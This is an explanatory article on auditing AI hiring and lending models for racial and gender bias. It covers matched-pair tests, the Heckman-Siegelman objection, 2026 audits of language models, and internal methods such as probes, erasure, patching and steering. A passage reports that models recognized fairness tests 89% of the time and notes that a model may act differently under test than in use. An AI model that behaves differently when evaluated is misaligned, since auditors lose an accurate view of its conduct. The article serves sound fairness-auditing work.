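Bommasani and colleagues then calculated the ratio separately for each position, which is how the federal guidelines apply it. For Black applicants, 10.6% of positions failed both the four-fifths rule and the significance test, and those positions received 25.9% of Black applicants' applications. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of positions failed, and those received 14.7% of their applications. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the rate of the most favored group in each of those positions, about 40,800 more applications would have gone forward.

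Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* gives an example of how equal overall recommendation rates can mask disparities within job types, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose a tool recommends 60% of Black applicants for warehouse jobs and 20% for finance jobs, and 40% of white applicants for each. If each group's applicants are split evenly between the two kinds of job, the tool recommends 40% of each group overall. The ratio of the overall rates is 1, but a Black applicant for a finance job is half as likely to be recommended as a white one.

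Testing hundreds of positions will turn up some failures by chance, so the researchers used a stricter significance test. Without this adjustment, 17.6% of positions would have failed for Black applicants. About 60% of applicants did not state their race, and the researchers think this made their figures too low, partly because they had to leave out positions where fewer than 30 people had stated it. The study can't show whether any of these models broke the law, because it has no data on how well the recommended applicants did the job or on whether a less discriminatory model was available.

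New York's guidance could lead to the same mistake. Bommasani and colleagues note that the city's worked example appears to combine data from several employers before calculating the ratios. A vendor that followed the example could publish a reassuring figure for a tool that fails for many individual jobs.

By pooling decisions across employers, an auditor can find applicants who were rejected for every position they sought, while each employer's own records show only one rejection. Of the people who applied to ten positions through pymetrics, 4% were recommended for none, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent.

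### How matched pairs isolate the effect of a name

None of these figures shows that race changed anyone's result, since applicants from different groups may have played the games differently. To test for that, researchers send in applications of their own. The best-known experiment is Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). The method has four steps:

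1. Write fictitious résumés suited to real job openings.
2. Assign each résumé, at random, a name typical of either Black or white Americans.
3. Send the résumés to employers and record which ones lead to a callback.
4. Compare the callback rates. Since only chance decided which résumé got which name, a gap too large for chance must come from the names.

Bertrand and Mullainathan sent résumés in response to job advertisements in Boston and Chicago, and those with white-associated names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-associated names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gives this gap as about 3.2 percentage points, on a base of 6.5%.

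Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters ran a much larger version for *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), sending about 83,000 applications to 108 of the country's biggest companies. Distinctively Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points. (Gao and colleagues cite 1.6 points for comparisons within the same employer and occupation.) A fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The average gap between men and women was close to zero, but some companies favored men and others favored women, so here too the average did not show how individual employers behaved.

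A human recruiter would notice the same résumé under two names, so studies of hiring discrimination vary the details and rely on averages. A model processes each file separately, so an auditor can submit one résumé twice, changing only the name, and compare the two decisions directly.

McNemar's test is the usual way to analyze such pairs. Suppose an auditor submits 1,000 pairs to a screening model and gets these invented results:

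| | Black-name version accepted | Black-name version rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **White-name version accepted** | 180 | 45 |
| **White-name version rejected** | 25 | 750 |

In 930 pairs both versions got the same answer, so those pairs show nothing about which name the model favors. The evidence is in the 70 discordant pairs, where the answers differ. If the name made no difference, these should split about evenly. With $b$ and $c$ for the two discordant counts, the test statistic is:

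$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(|45-25|-1)^2}{70} \approx 5.16$$

Anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so the model favors the white-associated names. The acceptance rates are 22.5% and 20.5%, an impact ratio of 0.91, so the model would pass the four-fifths rule. It would also pass the ordinary significance test, with a $z$ of 1.09, because that test ignores the pairing.

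McNemar's test detects only whether discordant pairs favor one name over the other. If the discordant counts had been 300 and 300, the statistic would be almost zero, although 600 applicants would have had a different result under the other name. Some models also give different answers to the same file on different runs. A careful auditor therefore reports the number of discordant pairs as well as their balance, and submits some files twice under the same name to measure how many changes are random. The mortgage study's results were good on both measures, with few discordant pairs and an almost even split between them.

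### The Heckman-Siegelman objection

In 1993, James Heckman and Peter Siegelman raised a more basic problem with hiring audits in which the Urban Institute had sent pairs of human testers to apply for jobs. Researchers can match testers only on qualities they can observe, but employers also respond to qualities the researchers miss. These may vary more in one group than in another, even if both groups have the same average.

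Suppose an employer calls back anyone whose total quality is above 2. Total quality is visible quality, which the researchers have matched, plus unseen quality. Unseen quality follows a bell curve and averages zero in both groups, but its standard deviation, or typical spread, is 1 in Group A and 1.5 in Group B.

| Visible quality of both testers | Callbacks, Group A | Callbacks, Group B |
|---|---|---|
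| **1** | 16% | 25% |
| **3** | 84% | 75% |

When visible quality is 1, a tester needs unseen quality above 1 to get a callback. That is more common in Group B, which has the wider spread, so researchers who sent out weak applicants would conclude that the employer discriminated against Group A. When visible quality is 3, a tester misses out only if unseen quality is below −1. That is also more common in Group B, so researchers who sent out strong applicants would conclude that the employer discriminated against Group B, even though it used the same bar for everyone.

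Paper résumés don't fully remove the problem, because an employer can still guess at what they leave out. An employer who thinks those missing qualities vary more in one group might be more willing to consider that group's applicants with weak résumés and less willing to consider those with strong ones.

David Neumark proposed a correction in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (2012). It requires résumés of more than one quality level and assumes that the employer values an improvement in visible quality equally in both groups. If the improvement moves one group's callback rate less, unseen quality must vary more in that group. In the example, raising visible quality from 1 to 3 moves Group A from one standard deviation below the bar to one above it, but moves Group B only from two-thirds of a standard deviation below to two-thirds above, so unseen quality must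 be spread 1.5 times as widely in Group B. The researcher can then find the visible quality at which each group has a 50% chance of a callback. Here it is 2 for both, so the employer holds them to the same standard. If Group B reached 50% only at 2.5, the employer would be holding it to a higher one.

In a 2019 paper, Neumark and Judith Rich applied the correction to earlier field experiments. The evidence of discrimination in housing held up, but about half of the estimates for hiring fell to near zero or lost statistical significance.

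A model that sees only the file is a simpler case, because the auditor controls everything it reads and there are no unseen qualities for it to respond to. If changing the name changes the answer more often than resubmitting an identical copy does, the name is the cause. Even if the model discounts one group's records because it learned in training that they predict performance less reliably, it is still treating the groups differently. US law generally counts acting on such a generalization as disparate treatment, even when the generalization is true.

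A model's gap between groups could shrink, grow or reverse depending on how close the test résumés are to its cut-off. An auditor who tests only strong résumés, or only a lenient setting, may get a result that doesn't hold for weaker résumés or stricter settings.

### Can an auditor change only race?

All of this assumes that a name signals only race, but *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) points out that names also convey education, income and citizenship. A model may mark down "Lakisha" because of what the name suggests about her parents' income. Using many names for each group helps average out the peculiarities of individual names, but not a difference that the whole group of names shares.

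A name can also be too weak a signal for a null result to mean much. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) that they did not measure how well their models recognized the names they used. They also cite evidence that models respond more favorably to an explicit statement of race than to an indirect signal such as dialect. A model that passes a name test might therefore still rate applicants lower because of the dialect they write in.

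Keita and colleagues used stronger signals. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymous résumés, covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, by adding names, honorifics, pronouns, affiliations and descriptive phrases. Models asked whom each version described identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions as intended at least 98.5% of the time. They identified the white versions only 8% of the time, mostly because they answered that they couldn't tell. Comparing the white versions with those four groups was therefore closer to comparing résumés that don't state an identity with résumés that do.

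The extra signals made the results harder to interpret. Five models estimated a salary for each version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. The male versions got higher estimates in all ten combinations of model and role, by 1% to 2.8%. But the male versions also had adjectives such as "decisive" where the female versions had "empathetic." A smaller experiment tested this wording separately from the name, honorific and pronouns. Where the name, honorific and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap, and the wording accounted for the rest. Whether to treat the wording as part of the gender signal or as different evidence about the candidate is a matter of judgment.

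Issa Kohler-Hausmann, a law professor at Yale, argues that this difficulty is built into the method. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019), she objects to the idea that race is a trait one could switch while everything else about a person stayed fixed. In her view, a racial category is made up of social facts, including where people live, which schools they attend, and how others interpret their actions. Removing all these facts would leave nothing recognizable as race, but if they are kept, switching race changes more than one thing. She concludes that deciding what counts as discrimination requires a theory of what the category is and why acting on it is wrong, and that no experiment can supply this theory.

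Keita and colleagues had a small version of this problem. Their Black versions listed affiliations that suggested a Black candidate. No equivalent affiliation suggests a white candidate, so the white versions listed an alumni network and volunteer mentoring instead. They acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of race from the effect of what those lines said.

One reply is that the experiment doesn't need to change anyone's race. D. James Greiner and Donald Rubin argued in 2011 that researchers can study the effect of *perceived* race by changing what a decision-maker believes about an applicant at a particular moment. Maya Sen and Omar Wasow suggested in 2016 that race is a bundle of elements, and that researchers can vary some of them, such as a name or a neighborhood, even if they can't vary race as a whole. Kohler-Hausmann would answer that someone still has to decide which elements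 belong in the bundle.

Her objection weakens a finding of no discrimination more than a finding of discrimination. If a model rejects a file under one name and accepts it under another, the name made the difference, and the complexity of race seems a poor reason to call that equal treatment. But suppose the model gives the same answer under both names and marks down graduates of historically Black colleges. An auditor who held the college fixed as a "qualification" would miss this, because they had already assumed that where someone studied is not part of race.

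### Audits of language models in 2026

Gao and colleagues tested fourteen language models on 24,024 pairs of résumés for about 6,000 real job postings. The résumés in each pair differed only in the name, and the models answered yes or no to each résumé. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, accepted only the white-name version in 953 pairs and only the Black-name version in 443. This is a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favor of white-associated names, about the same as Kline, Rose and Walters found among human employers.

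Of the thirteen newer models, nine significantly favored Black-associated names, by 0.4 to 3 points, and the other four showed no significant gap. Two of the nine results would not remain significant after correcting for the number of models tested. For gender, GPT-3.5-turbo favored men, and ten of the twelve newer models tested favored women. The researchers think later training to align the models with human preferences may have caused the reversal. The sample includes only one model from 2023, so it is hard to say how typical the old pattern was.

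The largest gap in favor of Black-associated names, 3.01 points, came from Llama-3.1-8B. That model gave different answers to the two halves of 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total, and many of those differences went against Black-associated names, which the average doesn't show. It was also the model that denied applications from Hispanic neighborhoods far more often in the lending tests by Agarwal and colleagues. The groups, signals and tasks all differed, but an employer or lender clearly shouldn't judge the model in general from one such result.

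A study of eleven models, summarized by Knowledge at Wharton, also found slightly higher ratings for women and racial minorities when only names and pronouns changed. The researchers had first tried impact ratios, which were too imprecise to support firm conclusions. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) found little or no bias from names in four models. But when the models chose between two résumés, the order of the résumés significantly affected the choice.

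Vohra and Ravikiran studied how much such features of a test affect its result. An earlier study of charitable aid had found that models favored minority applicants when rating requests one at a time, but penalized some of them when ranking several together. To see whether this also happened in hiring, lending and medical triage, Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 prompts to five current models, asking for ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings. None of the 36 planned comparisons with white applicants showed a significant difference after correction.

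The format of the test also affected the results. Candidates listed first in a ranking gained 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect on the same measure was 0.049. The difference between these figures is not statistically reliable, so the evidence suggests that list position can matter about as much as race or gender, but does not show that it matters more.

Side-by-side comparisons of identical résumés were useless because the models ranked the candidates as equal every time, whether they differed in race or only in a hobby. When the researchers asked an open question about the purpose of such a request, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. The researchers then disguised the test by mixing résumés of different quality and balancing them across groups, and the figure dropped to 2%. All their evidence about rankings comes from this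 disguised version.

They nearly made a serious error themselves. Rewording the instructions seemed to turn the result against Black applicants, with a gap of 0.32. But the two groups had received different applications in that part of the experiment. When the researchers compared the same applications, the gap fell to 0.01. They also planted bias in some results to check that their method would find it. The method measured a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish gaps of 0.10 or less from zero. A report of "no bias found" means little unless it states the smallest gap the method can reliably detect, because readers otherwise can't tell whether the audit could have found the bias in question.

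An audit's result also depends on the measure used. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, applied nine measures to a résumé-ranking system. Changes in applicants' scores and the share of applicants who kept their place on the shortlist stayed within tolerance for every group. Measures of how far applicants moved in the ranking, and of the ranking's quality, gave borderline results. One of those results came from the neutral version, which had no demographic signal, so the auditors would have been wrong to attribute every warning to bias.

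### What no test of outputs can establish

Even a well-designed test covers only a sample. If an auditor submits 1,500 pairs and the name never changes a decision, the true rate of changes could still be as high as 0.2%, at 95% confidence. For a tool that processes a million applications, that would be 2,000 people. The calculation also assumes that the test files resemble the real ones and that nobody changes the prompt. It gives no limit for a new job category or a stricter cut-off, so an auditor can't rule out latent dependence by testing a model as it is today.

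An auditor can cover more conditions by testing as many prompts as the budget allows, but no one has a list of all the conditions a model will meet. The auditor also can't be sure that a model behaves in ordinary use as it does in a test. Disguising the test makes the model less likely to recognize it, but the evidence that the disguise worked is the model's own answers about whether it detected the test.

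An auditor also cannot fully determine the cause of a decision from outputs alone. Some other property could explain why the model treats two neighborhoods differently, however closely the auditor matches them. And if two effects of race cancel within every application, the decisions will be the same as if neither existed.

In the extreme case, two models could give the same answer to every possible application even though only one infers the applicant's race along the way. No test of their outputs, however large, could tell them apart.

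## How does an auditor examine what happens inside a model?

An auditor has to look at more than the answers to tell apart two models that give the same answers for different reasons. The methods differ in how much they can prove. Some show that different features drive different groups' scores, and others show that a model's activations contain group information. Only interventions can show whether changing this information changes the decision.

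### Comparing explanations across groups

Some models use a short list of features, such as income, debt and length of credit history. For these, an auditor can start with feature attributions, which divide a prediction among the features. The most common kind is the Shapley value. Software adds an applicant's features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much the prediction moves when each feature arrives. (With 20 features there are about a million combinations, so in practice the software uses a sample.) In a linear model with independent features, the attribution for feature $i$ is simply:

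$$\phi_i(x) = \beta_i\,(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$$

Here $\beta_i$ is the feature's weight, $x_i$ is the applicant's value and $\bar{x}_i$ is the average value. If a lender's model gives 0.3 points for each $1,000 of income, someone who earns $10,000 more than average gets an attribution of 3 for income. An applicant's attributions add up to the gap between their score and the average score.

Mougan, State and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Demographic Parity*, turn attributions into a test of equal treatment:

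1. Take a trained model and compute attributions for a set of applicants, leaving out any attribution for the protected attribute.
2. Train a second classifier to predict each applicant's group from the attributions alone.
3. Try this classifier on new applicants and measure its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.
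4. If the AUC is significantly different from 0.5, conclude that the model treats the groups differently.

The test can find differences that selection rates miss. Suppose a model adds points for income to points for credit history. White applicants typically get +2 for income and −2 for credit history, and Black applicants get the reverse. The totals can have the same distribution in both groups, so the selection rates match, but the classifier can easily tell the groups apart from the separate points.

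An above-chance result shows that groups reach their scores by different routes. Ferrara, one of the paper's authors, takes it as proof that the model treats groups differently. That conclusion is too strong, because in the example the model applies the same formula to everyone, and the groups differ in their incomes and credit histories. When Mougan and colleagues tested a model that predicts income from US census data, education was a major source of the differences between racial groups. They call education a discriminatory proxy, but it is also a sensible predictor of income. Someone still has to judge whether the different routes are legitimate.

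In *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) reduce this problem by comparing similar people. They pick 50 people at random from each group and match each one with the most similar person in the other group, which gives 100 pairs. They then measure the distance between the two groups' attributions and shuffle the group labels many times to see how often a distance at least that large arises by chance. If it arises in 5% of shuffles or fewer, they class the model's process as unfair.

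The test distinguished fair from unfair models that the researchers had built on nine datasets, but the unfair models strongly favored one group, which made them easy to detect. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* notes that the experiments also showed a model can be fair in its process and unfair in its outcomes, or the reverse. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because 100 pairs may be too few to reveal a modest difference.

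A low attribution for the protected attribute doesn't show that a model is fair. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which researchers altered a model to lower that attribution, and the model remained unfair. Attributions can also change a lot when an input changes slightly. In *MESD*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) therefore make small changes to each applicant's data and compare how stable the attributions are across groups such as Black women and white men. But attributions can be equally stable for two groups and still emphasize different features. In their opening example, a model approves a white man because of his income and credit history, and a Black woman because of her zip code and debt ratio. If both explanations were equally stable, their measure would show no disparity.

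### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A language model that reads a mortgage application has no input labeled "race." If an attribution shows that a name lowered the score, the model might have responded to the race or social class the name suggests, or to an unusual spelling. An auditor has to look at the model's activations to find out what information it got from the name.

A linear probe takes the activations $h$ from one layer and estimates the probability that an applicant belongs to a particular group:

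$$\hat{p} = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

The auditor finds the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ by training on examples whose group is known, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The auditor then tests the probe on new names at every layer to see where the group information appears.

A successful probe may only have memorized the names. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) describes a check called a control task, in which researchers train a second probe on meaningless labels. An auditor could sort the names into two random groups and see whether a probe learns those just as well. A probe can also pick up a correlated feature. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) found that probes did better than chance even when the target feature was absent, as long as a correlated one was present.

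The outcome that the model predicts is one such correlated feature. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, a study of image models, calculate how well someone could guess a person's group from the outcome alone:

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{|\beta|}{2}$$

Here $\beta$ is the difference between the groups' outcome rates. If 90% of one group's borrowers repay and 70% of the other's do, $\beta$ is 0.2 and the AUC is 0.6. A probe that scores 0.6 on a repayment model may be detecting only repayment. A higher score would show that the activations contain information about group membership beyond what repayment reveals, but a lower score would not rule this out.

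Probes find only what the auditor trains them to find. A sparse autoencoder instead splits the activations into many features without being told what to look for. This is useful because a model can store more features than it has activations, so that each activation contributes to several features at once. In its simplest form, the autoencoder is a small network that converts $h$ into a longer list $f$ and then tries to rebuild $h$ from it:

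$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights to minimize $\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \gamma \sum_j |f_j|$. The first term penalizes errors in the rebuilt activations, and the second penalizes large entries in $f$ so that most entries are zero for any given input. Researchers then look at which texts activate each feature and try to name it.

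Sparse autoencoders have worked on models with billions of parameters since about mid-2024, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on models' internal mechanisms. But they don't always find a "race" feature. Tripathy and Buckmann tried one on their mortgage model and couldn't trace the difference between Black-associated and White-associated names to specific features.

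### Why reading the activations is not enough

Even a perfect probe doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe detects. Early research largely assumed that it does, according to *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021). Finding a feature with a sparse autoencoder also doesn't show whether the model uses it.

A model with only two activations can illustrate the problem. The first activation represents credit strength, and the second represents the group that the applicant's name suggests. Suppose the same application produces (2, 1) with a Black-associated name and (2, −1) with a White-associated name. The model multiplies each activation by a weight and adds the results to get a score. With weights of (1, 0), both versions score 2. With weights of (1, −0.5), the version with the Black-associated name scores 1.5 and the other scores 2.5.

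If the lender approves every score above 1, both applications succeed under either set of weights, so a matched-pair audit of decisions finds nothing. A probe reads the group perfectly in both cases, because the activations are identical and only the weights that come after them differ. An auditor who changes the group activation and recalculates the score can tell the two cases apart:

| Intervention on the Black-name application | Score with weights (1, 0) | Score with weights (1, −0.5) |
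|---|---|---|
| **None:** (2, 1) | 2 | 1.5 |
| **Erase the group activation:** (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| **Patch in the White-name activations:** (2, −1) | 2 | 2.5 |
| **Steer further toward the Black-name group:** (2, 2) | 2 | 1 |

The right-hand column shows latent dependence. If the lender raised the cut-off to 1.8, the model would deny the Black-name application and still approve its twin.

An auditor who could see scores as well as decisions would have found the gap without looking inside the model, since changing the name on an application is itself an intervention. An internal intervention also lets the auditor change the group information wherever it came from, including clues in the application that nobody thought to vary.

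### Erasure, patching and steering

Real models have thousands of activations per layer and spread group information across many of them, so each intervention in the table needs a more general form.

**Erasure** removes the information and measures what happens. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) sets out the logic, which an auditor could adapt as follows:

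1. Check that the model contains the group information.
2. Remove it and see whether the decisions change.
3. Remove the same amount of random information and check that this changes the decisions less.
4. Put the group information back and check that the original decisions return.

A common way to remove the information is *LEACE* (2023), which makes the smallest change that leaves both groups with the same average activations:

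$$h' = h - \Sigma^{1/2} P\, \Sigma^{+1/2}(h - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the activations vary together. The formula first uses $\Sigma^{+1/2}$ to rescale the activations so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally. Then $P$ picks out the direction in which the groups' averages differ, and $\Sigma^{1/2}$ reverses the rescaling. After the subtraction, no linear probe can do better than guessing on the data the auditor used to fit the formula, though a nonlinear probe may still succeed.

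If the auditor knows each applicant's group $z$, there is a simpler version:

$$h' = h - \Sigma_{hz}\Sigma_{zz}^{+}(z - \mathbb{E}[z])$$

With two groups, this shifts each group's average to the overall average and leaves the differences within each group alone.

Erasure can mislead when group membership correlates with something the model has good reason to use. Suppose the credit activation in the two-number example averages 2.2 for applicants with White-associated names and 1.8 for those with Black-associated names. *LEACE* then has to change the credit activation too in order to make the groups indistinguishable. Scores will change even with weights of (1, 0), and an auditor could wrongly conclude that the model was using race.

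He and colleagues prove a related result. When the group and the outcome are correlated, no erasure can remove linear information about the group both in the whole population and among people with the same outcome without also removing all linear information about the outcome. They tested *LEACE* on chest X-rays used to detect a collapsed lung, where the sensitive attribute was whether the patient had a chest tube. After erasure, a probe was worse at detecting chest tubes than a prediction based only on the diagnosis, but chest tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

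The researchers solve this by removing the difference between groups separately within each outcome. An auditor of a lending model could also fit the erasure on matched pairs, in which each financial profile appears once under each name. Credit strength and group would then be uncorrelated.

**Activation patching** swaps in activations from another input. Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026), in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, describe the standard procedure. The auditor runs the model on an application $x$ and on its twin $x'$, saving the activations from both. In a third run the model processes $x$ again, but the auditor replaces the activations of one component, such as a layer, with those from $x'$. The effect of component $k$ is the change in some output $M$, such as the approval margin:

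$$\Delta_k = M\big(f^{\text{patch}(k)}(x, x')\big) - M\big(f(x)\big)$$

Repeating this for every component shows where the name affects the decision. A small effect at every component would not show that the model is fair, because several components can contribute to the bias together. Anderson and colleagues ran a similar test on a model for tabular data, switching off its twelve layers one at a time. No layer accounted for more than 1.6% of the effect of race.

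For **activation steering**, Tripathy and Buckmann added multiples of the average difference $\mu^l$ from their mortgage study:

$$\tilde{h}^l = h^l + d\,\alpha\,\mu^l$$

Here $\alpha$ is the strength of the push. Setting $d$ to 1 steers toward the Black average, and −1 steers toward the White average. Testing both directions is useful because if both turned approvals into denials in a real model, the push might simply have disrupted the computation. In the two-number example with weights of (1, −0.5), only steering toward the Black average can turn an approval into a denial.

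The difference between groups kept growing in late layers, even though steering had little effect there. To test whether this growth was meaningless noise, Tripathy and Buckmann took the vectors from layers 40 to 46, added them at layer 24, where steering did work, and compared the results with those from layer 24's own vector.

The three interventions are closely related. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that deleting a steering vector's component from the activations is a special case of *LEACE*, which applies when the activations have zero mean, are uncorrelated and have equal variance. In practice, the interventions differ mainly in how realistic the resulting activations are. Patching uses activations that the model produced for another application, whereas steering can push activations far beyond any that a real application would produce.

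### A six-step audit

*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) presents a complete audit based on steering. In its main example, a bank wants to know whether a language model's credit ratings depend on gender.

1. **Determine the context.** The bank gives the model a written profile of each applicant, and the model answers "Good" or "Bad" for credit risk.
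2. **Define the requirements.** The ratings should not change with gender. (A requirement can also say that an output *should* change with something, such as a college admissions decision with grades.)
3. **Build test templates.** The researchers turned 1,000 German credit records into written profiles and set the applicant's gender to "unknown."
4. **Extract a steering vector.** They ran the model on sentences containing gendered language and found the direction in its activations that best tracked gender.
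5. **Test sensitivity.** They steered each profile between the masculine and feminine ends of this direction and recorded the probability of a "Bad" rating.
6. **Assess compliance.** The model passes if its average sensitivity is below a threshold.

The vector in step 4 refines the average difference that Tripathy and Buckmann used. It gives more weight to sentences that the model associates strongly with one gender, and it is computed relative to a neutral baseline, $\bar{h}_o$, the average activation for sentences with no strong association.

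In step 5, the auditor first removes whatever gender information the profile already carries. With $\hat{v}$ for the gender direction, scaled to length 1, the amount to remove is:

$$\rho_x = (h_x - \bar{h}_o)\cdot \hat{v}$$

The auditor subtracts this amount and then adds a chosen amount $\lambda$ of the steering vector $v$, which points in the same direction:

$$h'_x = (h_x - \rho_x \hat{v}) + \lambda v$$

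Every profile therefore starts from the same neutral point. The researchers moved $\lambda$ from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine) in steps of 0.2. They set the length of $v$ from the range of gender associations the model showed on a separate set of sentences. This keeps the steering closer to normal conditions than multiplying a difference by 40 would. They acknowledge that those sentences may not resemble the files in a real audit.

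Step 6 fits a straight line through the results. Its slope is the average sensitivity, $\bar{S}$. Because the values of $\lambda$ are balanced around zero, the slope is:

$$\bar{S} = \frac{\sum \lambda\, y'}{\sum \lambda^2}$$

Here $y'$ is the probability of a "Bad" rating after steering, and the sums cover every profile and every value of $\lambda$. The model meets the requirement if $|\bar{S}| \le \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the largest sensitivity that counts as negligible. If the average probability of a "Bad" rating fell steadily from 30% at the masculine end to 26% at the feminine end, the slope would be −0.02, a drop of 2 percentage points per unit of $\lambda$. In the two-number example, the slope of the score would be 0 with weights of (1, 0) and −0.5 with weights of (1, −0.5).

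Averaging can hide effects on individual applicants. If steering toward the feminine end raised the risk rating for half of applicants and lowered it equally for the other half, the average sensitivity would be zero and the model would pass. An auditor can catch this offsetting dependence by also reporting each applicant's slope. Fitting a straight line would also miss a model that penalized both extremes.

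It is also hard to tell what the vector contains. The gendered sentences include stereotypes about traits as well as words such as "she." For race, the researchers used texts in African American Language and White Mainstream English, so their race vector is partly a dialect vector. The résumé study by Keita and colleagues had the same problem with its gendered adjectives. An auditor who tests inside the model still has to decide what belongs to race or gender when choosing the texts.

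Steering might also disturb other information, such as the model's reading of an applicant's savings. To check, Cyberey and colleagues calculate how much of the variation in the model's output comes from each feature $x_i$, with and without steering:

$$S_i = \frac{\text{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[y \mid x_i]\big)}{\text{Var}(y)}$$

If steering affects only gender, these shares should barely move.

### Causal definitions of fairness

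Interventions measure causes, so they relate to research that defines discrimination in causal terms. Under the best-known standard from that research, counterfactual fairness, a prediction about someone is fair if it would have been the same had they belonged to a different group, with everything that group membership affects changed as well.

Suppose a model gives a Black applicant with a particular file a 60% chance of approval. Researchers estimate what the file would have looked like if the applicant had been white, and change it one step at a time (the numbers are invented):

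| What changes in the file | Chance of approval |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% |
| Name | 62% |
| Name and neighborhood | 67% |
| Name, neighborhood and income | 75% |

The *total effect* of race is 15 points, so the model is far from counterfactually fair. The *direct effect*, which a matched-pair audit measures, is the 2 points that come from changing the name alone. The other 13 points are *indirect effects* through neighborhood and income. *Path-specific fairness* lets someone decide which of these paths are objectionable. For example, if a bank argues that income is a legitimate reason for a decision but neighborhood is not, the relevant effect is 7 points.

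Anderson and colleagues summarize the total effect across $n$ people as the average size of the change:

$$\text{CF} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_x \big|P(\hat{Y}\mid x') - P(\hat{Y}\mid x)\big|$$

Here $x'$ is the version of person $x$ from the other group, and $P(\hat{Y} \mid x)$ is the probability the model assigns to the outcome. Because the formula drops the sign of each change, effects that help some people and hurt others cannot cancel out the way they can in the six-step audit.

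The hard part is deciding what $x'$ should contain. Anderson and colleagues tried two approaches on data about infections in young children and about reoffending. One changed only the recorded race. The other used a language model to predict which other features race would affect and change them too. They then discarded the 32% of files about children and 23% of files about reoffending that broke cause-and-effect patterns estimated from the data. The second approach makes the fairness score depend on the language model's predictions about race, so Kohler-Hausmann's objection about what race includes fully applies here.

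Anderson and colleagues also use patching to divide the effect of race inside the model. Write $a$ for the activations at one layer, and $a_x$ and $a_{x'}$ for their values under each version of the file:

$$\text{Direct} = P(\hat{Y}\mid x',\, a \leftarrow a_x) - P(\hat{Y}\mid x)$$

$$\text{Indirect} = P(\hat{Y}\mid x,\, a \leftarrow a_{x'}) - P(\hat{Y}\mid x)$$

An auditor measures the direct effect by changing the file while holding the layer fixed, and the indirect effect by changing the layer while holding the file fixed. These terms describe routes through the network, which don't correspond to the routes in the table. For example, an effect could bypass the layer and still come from the applicant's neighborhood.

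Steering and erasure test something narrower than counterfactual fairness. They show whether a decision depends on the model's own representation of race, regardless of whether the model inferred race from a name, an address or a combination of clues. This is close to the question in disputes about proxies. But if discrimination has lowered an applicant's income and the model responds only to income, changing its representation of race will have no effect, so the model could pass every internal test and still fail counterfactual fairness badly.

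Counterfactual fairness requires a model's prediction for a person to stay the same when their protected attribute is changed, but *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026) points out that it does not require the same features to drive the prediction. A model would satisfy it even if changing the attribute had several effects on the prediction, as long as they cancelled exactly for each person.

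### What access each method needs

| Method | What it can show | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Shapley values compared across groups** | Different features drive the groups' scores | Many altered inputs and the resulting scores |
| **Gradient-based attributions** | The same | The model's gradients |
| **Probes and sparse autoencoders** | The activations contain group information | Reading the activations |
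| **Erasure, patching and steering** | The decision depends on that information | Reading the activations and changing them while the model runs |

Of these methods, only Shapley values work with black-box access. All of them need some examples whose group the auditor knows, although sparse autoencoders need them only for interpreting features. The explanation tests require actual applicants, and many applicants don't state their race. For probes and steering vectors, the auditor can supply names or texts instead.

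An auditor needs white-box access to the particular model that makes the decisions. A steering vector is specific to one model, so a race direction found in a public model may not work in a vendor's customized version. The auditor would need to extract and check a new vector, and do so again after any update that changed the model's weights.

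## What have internal audits found in models whose decisions looked fair?

Several research teams have looked inside language models whose outputs had seemed fair, and all reported finding demographic information that could change those outputs. The evidence varies in strength, mainly because altering a model's activations can disrupt it in ways that have nothing to do with race or gender. The teams could look inside only models with public weights, most of them small.

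### The mortgage model

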